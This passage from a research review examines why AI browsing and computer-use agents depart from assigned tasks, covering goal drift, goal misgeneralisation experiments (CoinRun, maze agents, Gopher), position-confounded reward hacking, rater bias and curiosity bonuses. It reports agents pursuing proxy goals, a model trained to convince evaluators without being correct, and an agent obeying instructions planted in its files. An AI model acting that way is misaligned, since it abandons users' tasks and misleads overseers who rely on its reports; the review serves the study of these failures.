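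- Hidden operation blindness: it doesn't find a command that is out of sight, such as one inside a menu.
- Cognitive failure: it misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished.

Another language model labelled the failures, and each could receive more than one label. For GPT-5.4-mini, the most common type on the desktop tasks of OSWorld was cognitive failure, at 82.6%. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, it was grounding error, at 70.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to web pages having many small targets close together. They tested only 50 of the web tasks, but the result makes a stray click a plausible explanation whenever a browsing agent lands on the wrong page.

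The researchers compared the agent's written reasoning with the correct target to distinguish missed clicks from wrong choices. If the agent named the correct target in its reasoning but clicked elsewhere, they counted it as a grounding error. If it named something else, they looked for a misreading or a cognitive failure.

Grounding errors, misread screens and overlooked menus are clearly capability failures. Cognitive failure is a broader category that includes stopping too early and "solving a semantically different task". An agent that understood its instruction but preferred to look at photographs would probably be counted here too, because the taxonomy has no separate category for competing goals. A high rate of cognitive failure therefore doesn't show that every detour was a mistake.

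A mistake can also look more purposeful than it is, because agents seldom undo their mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful runs, pushed the agent off course partway through and watched whether it returned to the earlier correct state. They counted a return only if replaying the rest of the original actions still completed the task. Without an instruction to go back, EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, returned less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling agents to go back raised the rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points. The agents therefore had much of the ability they seemed to lack, but rarely used it unless told to.

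The test is strict, since an agent can sometimes finish a task without returning to exactly where it left off. Even so, the result means that a long detour is weaker evidence of attraction in an agent than in a person.

### Goal drift over long runs

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal over a long run. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's system prompt, or standing instructions, gave it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without telling it to change goals.

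The researchers calculated the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. They did this for a run with pressure, $\phi_e$, and for a baseline run without it, $\phi_b$. The drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent invests 80% of the budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Subtracting the baseline keeps a model that handles money badly even without pressure from appearing to drift.

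Weak instructions increased drift considerably. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only that goal and ignore emissions reduced drift for every model. Drift also grew when the agent had to spend a long time on a temporary goal before returning to its main one. Arike and colleagues found that drift was linked to pattern-matching, in which a model continues the pattern of its earlier actions. This tendency became stronger as the record of the run grew.

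Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, keeping almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. This is weak evidence against gradual drift as an explanation for the Yellowstone photographs, although an investment simulation is very different from a web browser.

Newer models drift much less under this pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave the models the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and asked them to continue. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of this test.

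Some of the recorded drift came from several models that invested new money correctly but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. GPT-5-mini drifted under one prompt, but not when told explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. In these cases the agent may have had the right goal but misunderstood what that goal required.

A detour may also continue through inherited drift, because an agent's input includes its own earlier steps. If a stray click leads to three pictures of geysers, a model that continues patterns may open a fourth because the record now looks like a browsing session. Nobody has tested this with photographs, and Menon and colleagues found that the effect varied a lot between the investment fund and a simulated emergency room.

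### What an observer needs to log

A video of the screen is not enough to separate these causes. An observer would need the following records:

| Record | What it helps to tell apart |
| --- | --- |
| The model's full input at each step, including summaries of earlier steps | Losing the instruction and departing from it while it was still in view |
| Each screenshot with the predicted click drawn on it | Missing a target and hitting a different one |
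| The text written before each action | A wrong position and a wrong intention |
| The screenshot after each action | An action that worked and one that silently failed |
| The content the agent turned to, including any instructions in it | Obeying the page, looking for useful information and browsing something unrelated |
| The rest of the run | Returning unprompted, carrying on and wrongly declaring success |
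| Repeated runs with and without the content | An effect of the content and general unreliability |

An agent's written reasoning needs careful interpretation. Choi and colleagues rely on it to identify the intended target, but in the experiments with restyled pages, GLM-4.1V often clicked a green item that its reasoning had not mentioned. If the reasoning mentions the code editor but the click lands on an advert beside it, a grounding error is likely. If the reasoning doesn't mention the advert, the observer also needs to know how far the click was from the editor.

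Liu and colleagues kept nearly all of these records for their phone agents, including screenshots, reasoning and the final result, but ran each combination only once. Repeated runs are needed to turn a description of a detour into evidence about its cause. If an agent leaves its task in 5% of runs with photographs on the page and 5% without them, the photographs probably had little effect. If the rate with photographs is 20%, the observer still has to replace them with equally prominent but dull pictures to find out whether the photographs' subject mattered.

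## Goal misgeneralisation: competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that leaves its task for striking photographs, but not for equally prominent dull pictures, may have learned a goal that its designers did not intend. If it pursues that goal competently and its training reward was correct, this is goal misgeneralisation. AI safety writers had discussed the underlying concern since at least 2016, and researchers first demonstrated the problem in small game-playing agents in 2021 and 2022. In one experiment, the agents had to choose between objects by colour or shape, the closest early parallel to a browsing agent drawn to pictures.

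### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a trained agent can fail in an unfamiliar environment. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything useful. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise a reward $R'$ different from the training reward $R$.

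To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions in one run:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The agent explanation is that the policy pursues one of many possible rewards $R$. The device explanation is that it follows a fixed rule $d$, which turns each observation into an action without aiming at anything. In both, $\eta$ is the weight given to each possible reward or device before we look at the run. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation makes its trajectories more probable, on average, than the device explanation does.

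Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent was goal-directed from artificial trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. In one, the agent kept heading for the goal's old square after the goal had moved. In another, it started from an unfamiliar square and moved at random unless it reached the one route it knew. The probability was above 99.9% for the first and about 7% for the second. The same calculation is hard for a web-browsing agent because someone would have to list the possible goals and weight them in advance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't specify how low a "low" reward must be.

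*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a broader definition that covers any learning system. The model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. "Capable" means that a little tuning, such as a different prompt or a short round of extra training, would make it do the task well. A browsing agent that leaves a programming task it could never have done might satisfy the first definition, but not this one.

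### How a correct reward leaves the goal open

Shah and colleagues illustrate the cause with an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user called Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. The first three flights below were the options in one of the two choices it learned from, and the last two are the options in a hypothetical new choice.

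| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Training | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Training | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| New | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |

The assistant agrees with Alice in training, but for different reasons. Alice takes the first flight because it avoids a stop, whereas the assistant would pick it on price and time of day alone. In the new choice, the assistant books the expensive night flight. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. The assistant needs an example where price or time of day decides Alice's choice, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

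Alice's feedback was correct throughout, whereas a misspecified reward favours something the designers do not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. A policy that exploits a misspecified reward scores well on it, as Langosco and colleagues point out, whereas a policy with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on the reward that trained it.

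Goal misgeneralisation and misspecification can occur together, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and they can be hard to separate in browsing agents. If designers object to detours through photographs but their reward checks only the final state of the computer, a habit of looking at photographs would be at least partly a specification problem, because the reward omits something the designers care about.

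### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach.

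The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, moving right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward. For comparison, slides by Langosco and colleagues show a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's image.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the number of coins it collects can mislead. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels, collecting the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that picked at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, and the researchers attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain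 view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's remedy, but this comparison does not depend on the remedy. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the trained agent's reward.

Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues report that goal generalisation improved greatly when just 2% of training levels (2,000 of 100,000) had randomly placed coins, and that more randomisation helped further. They gave the failure rates only in a chart. One commenter on an early account of the experiment, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read its chart as showing that randomising 2% of levels cut goal failures to a third, and noticed that capability failures became more common. Shah and colleagues instead varied how widely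 the coins were spread, and agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them everywhere.

Varied training does not always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

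### Working out which goal the agent learned

Either "move right" or "go to the wall" could explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well, because the coin had always been beside a wall. To distinguish between the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times.

The same network also included a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come, while the policy picked the actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Even in this small system, then, the critic and the policy followed different proxies.

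In a third game, the agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests after training, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

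*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds a check for whether an agent that earns low reward in games of this kind has lost its skills or is pursuing the wrong goal. It measures performance on levels where the intended goal and the proxy agree, and how well the agent achieves the proxy on levels where they disagree. Each level of the key game has at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably giving too much weight to keys.

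### Gopher's unnecessary question

Goal misgeneralisation can also happen in a language model without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, with ten worked examples of arithmetic. Each example had exactly two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$, and the computer in the example asked for both values before answering.

Gopher coped well with one or three unknowns, but it also produced a question when there were none. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and after the user answered 6, it correctly gave 8. The prompt's instructions were that the computer provides the value once it knows all the variables. Gopher could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, as did every example in the prompt.

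The table sets this beside three other examples from Shah and colleagues.

| Example | Intended goal | Goal that fits the behaviour | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Compute the answer with few questions | Ask something, then compute | The problem had no unknowns |
| Monsters | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | The run was longer, so the monsters died out |
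| Trees | Chop trees sustainably | Chop as fast as possible | The agent became good enough to clear the forest |
| Spheres | Visit coloured spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | The partner took a wrong order |

The monster game is relevant to long browsing sessions because nobody altered the environment. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on runs of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around and shields are useful. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent can therefore leave its training distribution just by running longer than it did in training.

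The sphere example arose in an existing agent that nobody had designed to fail. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, so following the partner earned reward. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and scored far worse than a random policy, even though its input included its penalties. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure.

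Shah and colleagues were less sure about a fifth example, in which the language model InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model might have learned from harmless questions to be informative, then done the same with harmful ones. But during training, the people comparing answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Without the training data, nobody can tell whether the goal misgeneralised or the feedback was wrong.

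### Colour or shape

The proxies in CoinRun and the cheese maze were directions and places, but Langosco and colleagues also tested a visual proxy. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It seemed to follow colour more than shape.

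*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) identifies flaws in this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of levels, this made the red line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible only about 20% of the time, so the agent had less opportunity to choose the line. The yellow of the gem also differed slightly from the yellow of the line used in training.

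They built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares with pure colours, visible shapes and no dead ends. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes. In the basic experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

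Competence was measured by episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random, and preference by which object the agent reached first. An agent heading for one object crosses the other by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of levels counted as a full preference for it.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. Several were equally competent but had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the gem, while others still chose the gem. A real preference for yellow over other colours, or for colour over shape, should not depend on whether the line is red or green.

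The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line or gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

In training, an agent earned the same reward whether it detected the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that relied on red would detect both the gem and a red line on a black background, while one that relied on green would miss the line and go to the gem. The apparent preference for yellow was at least partly an arbitrary detection rule, and the rule an agent learned varied with the random seed.

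Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$), less than the researchers expected.

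Some of the remaining variation probably comes from shape. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so that channel alone cannot make an agent choose the line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned both colour and shape. It is still unclear why 100 agents trained to reach a red line on black split about evenly when offered a yellow line and a red gem. The red line is visible in only one channel, so the researchers had expected no ambiguity. They conclude only that colour channels explain part of the behaviour.

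They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another was strongly drawn to purple lines, but did worse than a random agent when both lines used a single channel. If random seeds alone can produce such outliers in a small maze, one browsing agent's odd preference may not be typical of its training method, but retraining a frontier model 512 times to check is not feasible.

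In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek objects that varied in shape and colour. Shape generally influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did, the reverse of the original result. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The agents saw images with twice as many pixels along each side as in the original experiment, in mazes of only 8 by 8 squares, which may have made shapes easier to learn. Together, the experiments give no general rule for which visual feature an agent will learn to pursue.

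### Correct reasoning, wrong answer

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a counterpart to CoinRun in modern language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. Only correct answers were rewarded, but the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

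When tested on 135 new problems with the options shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly the same as guessing. The same model trained with shuffled answers got about 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, so a confounded reward does not always produce the wrong policy.

Some models still solved the problems but chose the wrong answer. One worked out that two prices differed by $2, which was option D, and then answered A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a strict check found the correct number in the reasoning but a wrong final choice in 19% of cases. A looser check by another language model gave a figure of 66%. Either way, the model had retained much of its ability, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a capability failure.

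Mishra and colleagues also asked the 1.5B model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The model chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first ordering might have concluded that training had given the model violent values. This was a single prompt, but it shows that a preference for one position can easily look like a preference for certain content.

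The results are relevant to browsing agents because they indicate that training can open a gap between a model's reasoning and its choice, like the one GLM-4.1V showed on the restyled pages. Recent models choosing from pictures of shop shelves also favoured the product labelled A, although nobody has traced that preference to a training reward. However, Mishra and colleagues studied multiple-choice answers with a deliberately extreme confound. A browsing agent has many more actions available, and the position of the right one usually varies.

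### Whether "goal" is the right word

A critic could object that none of these systems has a goal in the ordinary sense. The CoinRun agent may simply have learned to press right, and a policy of random rightward moves collected nearly as many coins. Shah and colleagues explicitly do not require a system to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it. On their account, even an image classifier that labels a husky a wolf because there is snow in the picture can have the misgeneralised goal of detecting snow, though it would be just as accurate to say that the classifier relies on snow.

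jbkjr and Langosco acknowledged the difficulty. They used "goal" in the sense of the intentional stance, in which an observer explains a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had intentions, and they wanted a more rigorous definition.

The word "goal" is useful when it predicts behaviour that a fixed response would not. The mouse in the cheese maze reached the same corner in mazes it had never seen, each of which required different moves. Brown and Young found further support by giving every object a score for each agent, with the formula used in the studies of edited photographs to convert utilities into choice probabilities. In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Training had rewarded only one object at a time, so nothing had forced the agents to rank the others consistently.

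This reply is more convincing about how the agents reach their targets than about how they choose them. A simple detector that responds more strongly to some colours would also produce a consistent ranking. The agents in the colour study navigated flexibly towards whatever their detector responded to, so calling the target a "goal" fits their route-finding but does little to explain why the target mattered. Researchers have since looked inside a similar maze network to see what it represents.

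A browsing agent could also combine skill with a crude goal. It might competently search, scroll and dismiss pop-ups to reach a page of photographs, yet be attracted by something as simple as a large block of saturated colour.

### Applying the definition to browsing agents

To show that a browsing agent's detour is goal misgeneralisation, an investigator has to establish three things.

The agent must have kept its competence. It should handle links, menus and search boxes properly during the detour, and under Shah and colleagues' definition it must also be capable of the assigned task. Researchers can check its general skills by testing it on pages where the task and the suspected goal lead to the same place.

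Goal misgeneralisation also requires a coherent alternative goal. The agent should reach the same kind of content from different starting pages and by different routes, and the investigator should rule out similar goals that could explain the same behaviour, as the passable wall did in CoinRun. An agent that ends up at mountain photographs might be seeking striking images, but it might also be opening the first search result or following the largest link.

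Finally, the new situation must differ from training in a way that separates the two goals. Checking this requires knowing what the agent's training included and what the reward favoured, which outsiders often don't know about commercial models. A single unlogged episode, such as the Yellowstone photographs, isn't enough to firmly establish any of the three conditions.

Some behaviour in controlled tests comes closer to goal misgeneralisation. When GPT-5.5 worked in a terminal, it followed most of the unrelated instructions that researchers had planted in its files. It was a competent agent, and "carry out every instruction in the input" is a coherent goal that would often match the user's wishes in training. However, we lack evidence that training rewarded this goal and following the user's wishes equally. If OpenAI's training had included planted instructions and rewarded the model for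 following them, the reward would have been misspecified. If it had included them and penalised obedience, the model would have failed to learn a distinction that was present in its training.

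## How training could produce a preference for striking content

Whether an agent's detour from its task counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on what its training rewarded, and the makers of commercial browsing agents publish little about that. A preference for striking content could have arisen in at least five ways. Prominence may have been a good clue to the right answer during training, or the agent may have copied human habits. The people or models that scored its work may have favoured attractive results. The agent may also have received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, or its developer may have trained it to play a curious character. Published reports document parts of some of these explanations, but nobody appears to have traced a browsing agent's detour to any of them.

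### How one agent learned to use a screen

*UI-TARS* (2025) gives an unusually full account of such training for the small open agent that responded most to text size and typeface on the restyled pages. The developers started with Qwen-2-VL, a general vision-language model, and trained it further on about 50 billion tokens of material about using computers and phones. Some of this material trained the model to describe screenshots and locate buttons. The rest included recordings of people carrying out tasks. Annotators wrote and refined an instruction, then performed the task, and the developers filtered the recordings for quality.

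The agent then made recordings of its own by attempting tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs. Three filters determined which of them the next version would learn from:

1. Fixed rules removed recordings with obvious faults, such as redundant actions that changed nothing on the screen.
2. A vision-language model scored the rest, and the developers dropped those below a threshold.
3. People inspected some of the remainder, found the step where the agent went wrong and kept only the steps before it.

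Annotators also paired the agent's mistakes with corrections, and a final round of training made the agent more likely to produce the corrections and less likely to repeat the mistakes. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that adds reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks in sandboxed environments.

### Prominence as a clue to relevance

Web designers usually make important things easy to see. A "Buy" button is large and bright, while the link to the returns policy is small and grey. If training rewards an agent for clicking the right item, the agent may learn to use prominence as a shortcut for finding it.

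Suppose the right item is the most prominent one on 90% of training pages. An agent that always clicks the most prominent item then earns 90% of the available reward without reading anything. On pages where the most prominent item is nearly always an advert, the same rule might be right only 10% of the time. If the training reward was correct, this failure would be goal misgeneralisation.

The prominence rule earns less reward when a task takes several clicks. The web recordings that UI-TARS took from public datasets average 7.1 steps. If every step has to be right and the agent is rewarded only at the end, a rule that is right 90% of the time at each step earns the reward on only $0.9^7$, or 48%, of seven-step tasks. A reward for the final result therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to read than a reward for each click does.

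In practice an agent would probably combine prominence with what it reads. In the example, prominence alone favours the brighter of two items by odds of 9 to 1. If the wording favours the plainer item by 20 to 1, and the two clues are independent, the combined odds are 20 to 9 for the plainer item. An agent that chose in proportion to these odds would still click the brighter one 31% of the time. If the wording favoured the plainer item by 1,000 to 1, as it might when the choice is between a code editor and a photo gallery, it would click the brighter one only 0.9% of the time. Over a hundred such choices, that gives a 59% chance of at least one wrong click.

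The evidence that agents learn a preference for striking content is indirect. Coloured backgrounds and larger cards drew more clicks on the restyled pages, and Yu and colleagues suggest that agents and people "have internalized similar layout priors". But the researchers compared agents that were already trained and did not vary the training.

The training of UI-TARS includes some material that could encourage a preference for striking content and some that could discourage it. The developers drew conspicuous markers on screenshots, in varying colours and sizes, and used them in tasks such as describing the marked element. In those examples, a bright mark does identify the relevant element. However, they also trained the model to find millions of ordinary elements from written descriptions, and they stress that many elements on a screen are tiny icons. The public web screenshots they used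 have an average of 6.7 labelled elements each, so always picking the most prominent one would be right about 15% of the time. This training would therefore probably remove a pure prominence rule, but it might leave a weaker tendency to favour prominent items when the choice is otherwise close.

This explanation predicts that the preference will depend on the training pages. Two copies of an agent should end up with opposite tendencies if one is trained on pages where prominent items are usually right and the other on pages where they are usually wrong. A few counterexamples might be enough to weaken the shortcut, as a few randomly placed coins were in CoinRun. The explanation also predicts that the agent will have no special interest in scenery, so a large, bright tax form should distract it as much as a large, bright waterfall.

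### Copying people

An agent can also learn by imitation. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded human actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_n \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid x_n)$$

Here $a_n$ is what the person did in situation $x_n$. This objective doesn't distinguish useful actions from idle ones. If people take an idle action at one step in a thousand, and nothing in the situation predicts when, the policy that best fits the recordings will do so at the same rate.

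The recordings used to train UI-TARS are an unlikely source of a preference for striking content. They show annotators performing assigned tasks, not people using their own computers at leisure. *UI-TARS* describes most recorded datasets as "idealized, error-free" because annotators make sure that each action meets expectations. The developers also cleaned the written tutorials they used to teach reasoning. They selected about 6 million from two large collections of web text and images, removed the advertisements, and had a language model rewrite the text to cut irrelevant material.

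General pretraining on human writing is a more plausible source, and is the basis of Zvi Mowshowitz's joke about an engineer taking a break. This is still conjecture, because no experiment appears to have changed how often breaks are mentioned in a model's training data and then measured how often the model takes one.

Clean recordings could also make detours longer, because an agent trained only on flawless work has never seen anyone close the wrong page and return to the task. To address this, the UI-TARS developers had annotators continue from the agent's mistakes. If the agent had closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, for example, the annotator would acknowledge the mistake, reopen the page and try again. They trained the agent only on the corrected steps, so that it learned to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. An agent without such training might open a gallery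 by accident and stay there because it had no example of leaving.

If imitation causes detours, they should resemble human breaks. They should be more common after long, tedious work and should lead to things people look at when they are avoiding work, including football scores and plain-text forums. Changing the colours on the page should affect them much less than a prompt that casts the model as a tired engineer.

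### Raters who favour attractive results

Training often relies on a person or another model to judge the agent's work. If these judges slightly prefer runs that end on a good-looking page, the agent can get a higher score by finding good-looking pages. This would be reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the reward itself would favour good-looking pages.

Suppose that a rater comparing two equally successful runs chooses the more attractive one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the attractive run has a utility advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the rater prefers a successful run to a failed one 99% of the time, the advantage of success is about 4.6, or eleven times as large. This bias would determine which of two suitable hotels the agent books, but it would rarely reward the agent for abandoning the booking to look at photographs.

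Training is more likely to reward striking content if the rater can't tell whether the task succeeded. A model that judges a run from its final screenshot sometimes gets this wrong, and an attractive page might make a failed run look better than it was. Vision-language models tend to choose flattering photographs of hotels and houses, so a model used as a rater could pass that preference on to the agent.

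UI-TARS is the nearest documented example, since a vision-language model scored its recordings. Nobody appears to have checked whether those scores favoured attractive pages. The other filters would have caught some detours but not all. A reviewer who noticed the agent opening a gallery would presumably mark that step as the error and discard the rest. The rule against actions that change nothing would not catch scrolling through photographs, because each scroll changes the screen.

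An agent trained this way should end its runs on attractive pages more often than it passes through them, particularly if the rater sees only the last screenshot. Its visual preferences should also match those of its raters. If developers replaced the raters with a program that checks the final state of the computer, further training should not strengthen the agent's preference for attractive pages.

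### Novelty bonuses

Some tasks give an agent no reward until it has done a long series of things right, and an agent that acts at random may never get there. Researchers therefore sometimes add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the total reward at step $t$ as

$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

where $e_t$ is the reward for the task and $i_t$ is the bonus.

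In one common version, called curiosity, the bonus is the error in predicting what will happen next. A second network tries to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The bonus is high when the prediction is poor:

$$i_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

The current observation is $x_t$, the action is $a_t$, and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a compressed description of the next observation. As the prediction network learns about a place, its errors and the bonus shrink, which encourages the agent to move on.

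This fails when something is impossible to predict. The standard thought experiment is a "noisy TV" that shows a random picture whenever the agent changes the channel. With 1,000 equally likely channels, even a perfect predictor gives each picture a probability of one in a thousand, so every channel change earns a bonus of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. Unlike the bonus for walking down a corridor, this bonus never fades.

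*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents that received a reward only at the goal never found it. With a curiosity bonus added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes the agent as "sometimes" trapped, which is more accurate than the popular story that it watches television for ever.

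Agents can also produce the stimuli that attract them. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) found that a curious agent in a 3D maze learned to keep firing because this produced unpredictable images. OpenAI suggests that the scoreboard's hard-to-predict flashing after a strike attracted a curious agent in a bowling game. That agent played better than agents trained directly on the game's score, so in this case the attraction helped.

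### Fixing the noisy TV

Rewarding an agent for its prediction error can draw it to unpredictable noise, such as television static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the method and this problem to 1991, along with the first proposed solution, which was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because it can't get better at predicting it.

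*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) returns to this idea and tests several bonuses in a grid where half the cells always show the same pattern and the other half show new static on every visit. With one of the 1991 methods, the system finished with an average error of 7.11 on the fixed patterns. That is close to the error of about 7.07 that a perfect predictor has on the static, so the system had learned almost nothing about the half of the grid that it could have learned.

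Savinov and colleagues instead gave their agent a bonus only for observations more than a set number of steps away from anything in its memory. Changing the channel takes one step, so it gets no bonus. Their agent reached the goal at least twice as often as the ordinary curious agent in mazes with very sparse rewards. The same rule would give little reward for browsing a gallery, where the next photograph is always one click away.

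Random network distillation, the method named in the 2018 paper's title, trains the predictor to copy the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for the current observation. The correct output for a given picture never changes, so a familiar picture stops earning a bonus even if it appears at random. OpenAI describes the method as immune to the noisy TV. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a bonus can resist a TV that flips between a few preset images and still trap an agent in front of one that shows an endless series of new images. A large online photo library is much more like the second TV.

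### Curiosity on a real desktop

Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenExplorer*, used a curiosity bonus to train a small vision-language model on a real Linux desktop. Their world model, the network that makes the predictions, estimated what the next screen would look like. If $o'_t$ describes the actual screen after the action and $\hat{o}_t$ the predicted one, the visual part of the bonus is

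$$r_{\text{world}}^{\text{vis}} = 1 - \text{sim}(o'_t, \hat{o}_t)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how similar the two are. There is a matching term for the text on the screen.

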